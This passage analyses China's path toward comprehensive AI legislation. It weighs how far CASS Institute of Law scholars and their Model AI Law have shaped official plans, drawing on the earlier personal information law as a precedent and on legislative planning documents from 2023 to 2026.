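At the 2024 symposium, Zhou urged China to press ahead with AI legislation because he thought existing AI rules ranked too low in the legal system, covered too little and provided too few regulatory tools. Two years later his colleague Zhi Zhenfeng, who favors field-by-field rules first, told Legal Daily that court decisions and local experiments would provide experience for a unified national law.

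Zhi set three conditions for that law. Legislators should understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules and their enforcement work. Zhi attached no date or measure to any of these conditions, so both supporters and opponents of early legislation could claim that the facts support their position.

The two men agree on much of what the law should contain. Zhi wants clearer rules on training data and on how liability is divided among developers, providers and users. He also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and tolerance for honest mistakes. The Model AI Law has provisions on all of these. It also leaves many details to other regulations, so passing it would not end the field-by-field rules that Zhi prefers.

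Some of the Model AI Law's probable co-authors also favour going step by step. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with guidance from courts and regulators, local pilots, and narrow laws for urgent problems, while work on a comprehensive statute continued. Since Zhou's own team probably includes people who hold this view, Zhou and Zhi seem to disagree mainly about timing.

But the timing of a law matters because a single AI authority with power to issue permits would normally need a statute, whereas the CAC can keep adding departmental rules without one. The longer China regulates field by field, the more companies and ministries will have invested in the present division of powers, and the harder it will be to move those powers to a new office. Zhi did not call for a single regulator in the interview. On the question of a single regulator, waiting would favour the arrangement in the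 March 2024 draft over Zhou's.

Zhang Linghan's writing also shows that someone can support quick, targeted rules now and still want a single law later. In the symposium she supported a statute under which regulators would grade AI systems and revise the grades as the technology changed. Only critical AI would carry the heavier duties, and scientific research and free open-source AI would be exempt.

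Scholars at other universities are divided along similar lines. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University favoured moving quickly in small steps. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, praised the existing approach in the same Legal Daily article as Zhi, but he wanted new legislation to concentrate on an overall framework for who decides what and by which procedure. Zhou's bill has a similar purpose, although Dai didn't endorse it or propose a National AI Office.

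## What the legislative record shows about the institute's influence

A team from the CASS Institute of Law has written a bill at the government's request at least once, but that bill dealt with personal information, not AI. Such a commission is probably the strongest of the five channels the institute has to the State Council and the NPC. The others are expert meetings at the Ministry of Justice or the Legislative Affairs Commission, internal policy reports, comments on published drafts, and NPC deputies' proposals to the congress. No public evidence has emerged that the Model AI Law has reached either body through any of these channels.

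### The personal information draft of 2005

Zhou Hanhua, who led the earlier team, described its work in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview he gave as vice president of the institute. In 2001 China's leaders set up a group under Premier Zhu Rongji to spread the use of information technology. In 2003 the group's working office under the State Council commissioned the CASS team to study the protection of personal information.

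The team studied other countries' laws and conditions in China, finished an expert draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006. Zhou Hanhua gave two reasons for the project: the government was opening up its own records and had to protect the people named in them, and the European Union's 1995 data protection directive had become influential abroad.

The project lost its sponsor in 2008, when a government reorganisation moved the work to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less impetus. Zhou Hanhua also thought there had been less need for the law then, because cloud computing and big data were new and had not yet caused many privacy problems.

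The personal information protection bill did not pass quickly after entering the legislature's plan. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* shows the bill in the Standing Committee's five-year plan for the term that began in 2008, in the category for bills that needed more work. It moved to the top category only in the plan for the term that began in 2018, and the committee passed the law in August 2021. In the meantime, lawmakers addressed the subject piecemeal, through the Criminal Law in 2009, a Standing Committee decision in 2012 and the consumer protection law in 2013. Zhou Hanhua considered such laws either limited to one sector or too general to implement.

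By the time work resumed, the drafters had changed. NPC Observer names the principal ones as the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office (the CAC) and the Legislative Affairs Commission. The Standing Committee's leadership submitted the bill, rather than the State Council, whose office had ordered the 2005 draft. The change of drafters, along with changes in technology and law, may help explain why so little of that draft is visible in the final text.

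Zhou Hanhua may have had more influence on the second effort. DigiChina described him as an expert involved in both, though it didn't mention a formal role for him in the later one. In a 2018 paper, he argued that a privacy law should give companies incentives to protect data and not rely on penalties alone. He told DigiChina that the official draft reflected this idea. For example, it let companies decide when to audit themselves and what to focus on, and required stricter audits only where regulators saw improper or risky conduct.

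His paper came before the official draft, as one would expect if it had influenced the drafters. But he didn't say they took the idea from him, and he acknowledged that some provisions resembled the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### The other four channels

The institute's AI scholars may well attend expert meetings on the AI law, but no invitation from the Ministry of Justice or the Legislative Affairs Commission has become public. In its work plan for 2026, the NPC Standing Committee promises more contact with the China Law Society, leading state think tanks and research institutes, so that their research is put to use. This covers the CASS institute, and Zhou Hui through his post in one of the society's associations, but it also covers many other institutions and scholars.

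Internal policy reports are harder to assess because they are normally confidential. No report from the institute on the AI law has surfaced, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't sent any.

The clearest case of scholars changing an AI text through comments involves a CAC rule rather than a law. In April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) reports that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final measures, published in July, reflected many of the experts' suggestions, but it is hard to say how much was due to the scholars and how much to the companies. The paper's account of the episode doesn't name the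 CASS institute. No one can comment on the AI law in this way until officials publish a draft.

Thirty deputies acting together may submit a bill directly to the NPC. There are no known reports of deputies submitting the Model AI Law or a proposal based on it.

### From an "AI Law" to "comprehensive legislation"

AI legislation has been on official lists every year since 2023, but the wording has changed.

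| Plan | What it included |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | A draft "Artificial Intelligence Law" for the NPC Standing Committee |
| State Council, 2024 | The same draft law, again as a preparatory project |
| NPC, 2025 | AI legislation |
| State Council, 2026 | Faster "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2026 | Research and drafting on the healthy development of AI, with review "as circumstances allow" |

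The plans for 2023 and 2024 named a particular bill, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Legal 500 records the 2025 entry but doesn't quote it. Both 2026 plans came out on May 11, and the passages Legal Daily quoted don't name a bill. "Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) could still mean a single AI law, but it gives the drafters more freedom over the title and structure. The State Council also asked for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains, so it evidently doesn't expect one statute to cover everything.

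The Standing Committee was more cautious than the State Council. Its plan lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for a first review, and a third group of preparatory projects that "relevant parties" are to research and draft. AI is in the third group. The same sentence in the plan includes a law on online abuse, and the CAC and other departments published a full draft of that law in July. A project in the third group can therefore move quickly once an agency has a text ready.

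On March 9, 2026, Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, promised more research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster legislative research on AI, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

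In May, vice-minister Wu Zeng said the government would speed up the "study and advancement" (研究推进) of comprehensive AI legislation, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网). MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) left out "study" in its summary, which makes the bill sound closer than it may be.

The NDRC, the economic planning agency, has used stronger language. Its spokesperson Jiang Yi said on July 31 that it would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", according to the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体). On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" (基础性综合性) legislation. Wang said the legislation would provide the main framework for China's AI laws and regulations, according to Caixin.

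The word "basic" isn't in the May plans. The word may suggest a law of general rules that leaves the details to other texts, although one adjective at a press conference is weak evidence. None of these reports gives a date for a draft.

### Who is writing the official text

No agency has publicly said it is drafting the law. The Ministry of Justice is a candidate because it sometimes writes bills itself, and Wu gave the Arbitration Law as an example. The NDRC's two statements suggest it has a large say in the policy, but they don't show that its staff are drafting the law.

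The newsletter Geopolitechs described the Legislative Affairs Commission as responsible for drafting the bill. This seems to conflict with the 2023 and 2024 plans, under which the State Council was to submit the bill to the legislature. Drafting may have moved to the commission since then, as it did with the personal information law, or the newsletter may have meant the commission's later work on a government bill.

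A draft may already exist inside the government, but none is public, and no official has named the scholars advising on it. The closest thing to a link between scholars and the government's drafting is a 2024 MLex report that the team behind version 2.0 of the Model AI Law included unnamed government advisers.

The national drafters will also have local laws to draw on. The state news weekly Liaowang (瞭望) reported in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had AI bills at first reading, while Guangzhou's was close to its third. Some local bills go beyond existing national rules. Jiangsu's would require AI providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance to the people affected, and Hangzhou's has a provision against companies using AI as a pretext for dismissing workers.

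Liaowang asked Zhang Linghan and Wen Yuheng, both of China University of Political Science and Law, to comment on these bills. Zhang, who now heads the university's AI law institute, said that the local laws were exploring the way for national ones. A press interview does not show that either scholar advised the national drafters, and the same applies to Legal Daily's interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS institute.

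### Wang Hongyu's case for a gradual approach

The fullest public account of the legislature's thinking is a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, an official in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. He gave it at an internet law conference in Beijing, three months after Zhou Hui's team published version 2.0. The newsletter Geopolitechs called him the office's director and argued that the commission must have approved the speech. MLex later described him as a division chief, a more junior post, so the speech may carry less authority than Geopolitechs assumed.

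Wang warned against exaggerating the risks of AI at an early stage and said that failing to develop would be the greatest insecurity. He wanted courts and lawmakers to begin by interpreting existing law to settle urgent questions, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could then make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars. Where companies still faced serious legal problems, the legislature could amend existing laws or pass short, narrow ones. A general AI law should cover only the basic questions that all AI raises.

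Zhou Hui had argued nearly the opposite in May 2024, when he urged China to press ahead with an AI law. The legislature's next step followed Wang's order more closely. In 2025 it added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. The commission's spokesman presented the amendment as a response to new challenges from AI, according to *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025). Geopolitechs predicted after the speech that an AI law was at least two or three years away. Almost two and a half years later, there is still no public draft.

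Wang returned to the subject in an article in *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that the article built on his speech and signalled new priorities while keeping to the earlier thinking. Wang's article appeared shortly before the State Council called for faster comprehensive legislation. Work on a general law can speed up while narrower rules continue, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

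### Four tests of the Model AI Law's influence

There is no record of a government office commissioning the Model AI Law. The heading of version 1.0 credits a CASS research project on AI ethics review, so the work had the backing of a state academy. That is weaker backing than the 2003 commission, which came from the part of the government then responsible for the policy. An office may have requested the draft privately, but the drafters would have had good reason to mention such a request, as Zhou Hanhua did.

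The timing also makes it less likely that Zhou Hui's team put an AI law on the agenda. The State Council announced its plan for one in May 2023, according to DigiChina, and the Model AI Law came out that August. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese experts and officials were discussing a comprehensive law before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Individual CASS scholars may have contributed to that discussion, but the Model AI Law came too late to prompt the State Council's plan. It could still influence the content of the official bill, because the drafters have had access to it for over three years.

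Without an official AI bill, it is impossible to judge properly whether the official wording matches the institute's. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is too general to use instead. In Legal 500's summary, the state supports innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, which are aims that almost any AI law would share.

The State Council's 2026 plan has one possible echo of the Model AI Law, its mention of data, computing power and algorithms. But the March 2024 scholars' draft also mentions all three, and the State Council wants to cover these subjects in addition to the comprehensive law. The AI passages in the two 2026 plans don't mention a negative list or a single AI authority, the features that would be easiest to trace to Zhou Hui's team.

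Even if the official bill included a negative list, that by itself would not show that the idea came from the Model AI Law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI laws in 2022, a year before the Model AI Law. Liaowang describes their approach as assessment in advance for high-risk uses, and disclosure in advance with later controls for the rest. The Model AI Law's division between permits and filing is stricter but has a similar structure. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the bill also shared details with the Model AI Law, such as a permit requirement that begins at the research stage.

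Finally, no known official statement credits the Model AI Law. Geopolitechs' summary of Wang's speech doesn't mention it, nor do the reports of this year's press conferences. Official credit is the weakest of the four tests, because officials presenting a bill have little reason to name the scholars whose work they used. Even for the personal information law, much of what is known about the scholars' role comes from Zhou Hanhua himself.

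### Whether scholars lead or follow

If the official AI law eventually resembles the institute's work, the scholars may simply have been following signals from officials. Zhou Hanhua described Chinese lawmaking as "top-down", with the central leadership pushing it forward. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan requires its staff to refer major legislative questions to the Party's Central Committee. A scholar who wants officials to read a bill therefore has good reason to choose a subject the leadership has already approved.

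Much of the timing fits. Zhou Hui's first version came about three months after the State Council's announcement. In October 2025 the Party adopted recommendations for the new five-year plan that included better laws on AI, and by January 2026 China Daily was quoting Zhou's commentary on them. Zhejiang University's team launched its bill in September 2026 after nearly half a year of drafting, so it must have begun around the time of that spring's official promises. Zhi Zhenfeng's preference for regulating field by field also resembles what Wang Hongyu had said two years earlier, though Zhi may well have reached it independently.

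Official signals don't explain everything Zhou Hui's team did. It published version 3.0 in June 2025, after the government had given other legislation priority. It has kept the negative list through every version, although no official is on record asking for one. A team that only followed signals would probably have dropped the permit system when Wang and others began to stress development. The later versions did add more help for companies, which fits that emphasis, but the team may also have been responding to criticism of version 1.0 from outside the government.

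The scholars' drafts seem to have influenced other academics. In 2024 the editors of Beihang University's social science journal wrote that the Model AI Law and the March 2024 draft had helped make support for AI legislation the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed about its aims and rules. The editors were introducing articles by several of the drafters, so they had some reason to stress the drafts' importance. Still, officials who consult legal scholars are now more likely to hear that China needs an AI law, partly because of the work of Zhou Hui's team.

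On the public record, official announcements came first where the institute and the government agree, and the institute's more distinctive proposals have had no visible official support. A published bill with a negative list close to Zhou Hui's, or a list of the experts the drafters consulted, would be the first strong evidence of direct influence.
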